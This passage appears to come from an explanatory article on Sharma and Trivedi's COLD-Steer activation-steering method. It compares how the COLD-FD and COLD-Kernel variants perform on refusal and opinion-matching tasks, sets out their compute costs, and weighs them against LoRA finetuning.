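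The gains were much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. On refusal, COLD-FD raised Llama-2-7b-chat's score in the two-choice test from 62% to 98%. When GPT-5-mini judged the model's written replies for the same behaviour, the score barely moved, from 4.88 to 4.92 out of 10. Sharma and Trivedi think multiple-choice examples may be a poor way to teach a model to write its own answers.

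The ranking of the two versions reversed on another task, which was to match the spread of opinions in different groups of Americans. With ten examples, COLD-Kernel more than halved the divergence between Llama's answers and those of each group, while COLD-FD had little effect for most groups, a difference Sharma and Trivedi could not explain.

COLD-FD also needs two passes through the model for each query and must store g, which can be as large as the model. On the two-choice test, it took 3.6 times as long as the unsteered model, though this was still faster than putting ten examples in the prompt. COLD-Kernel took twice as long.

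When the examples stay the same for every query, as they did in these tests, a developer could update the model's weights with the training step and avoid the second pass. Sharma and Trivedi did not compare their method with ordinary finetuning on the same 50 examples. The cleaning company wants the same refusals every day, so LoRA is probably the better choice for an open model. COLD-Steer makes more sense for a behaviour the developer needs only briefly or wants to try before training.
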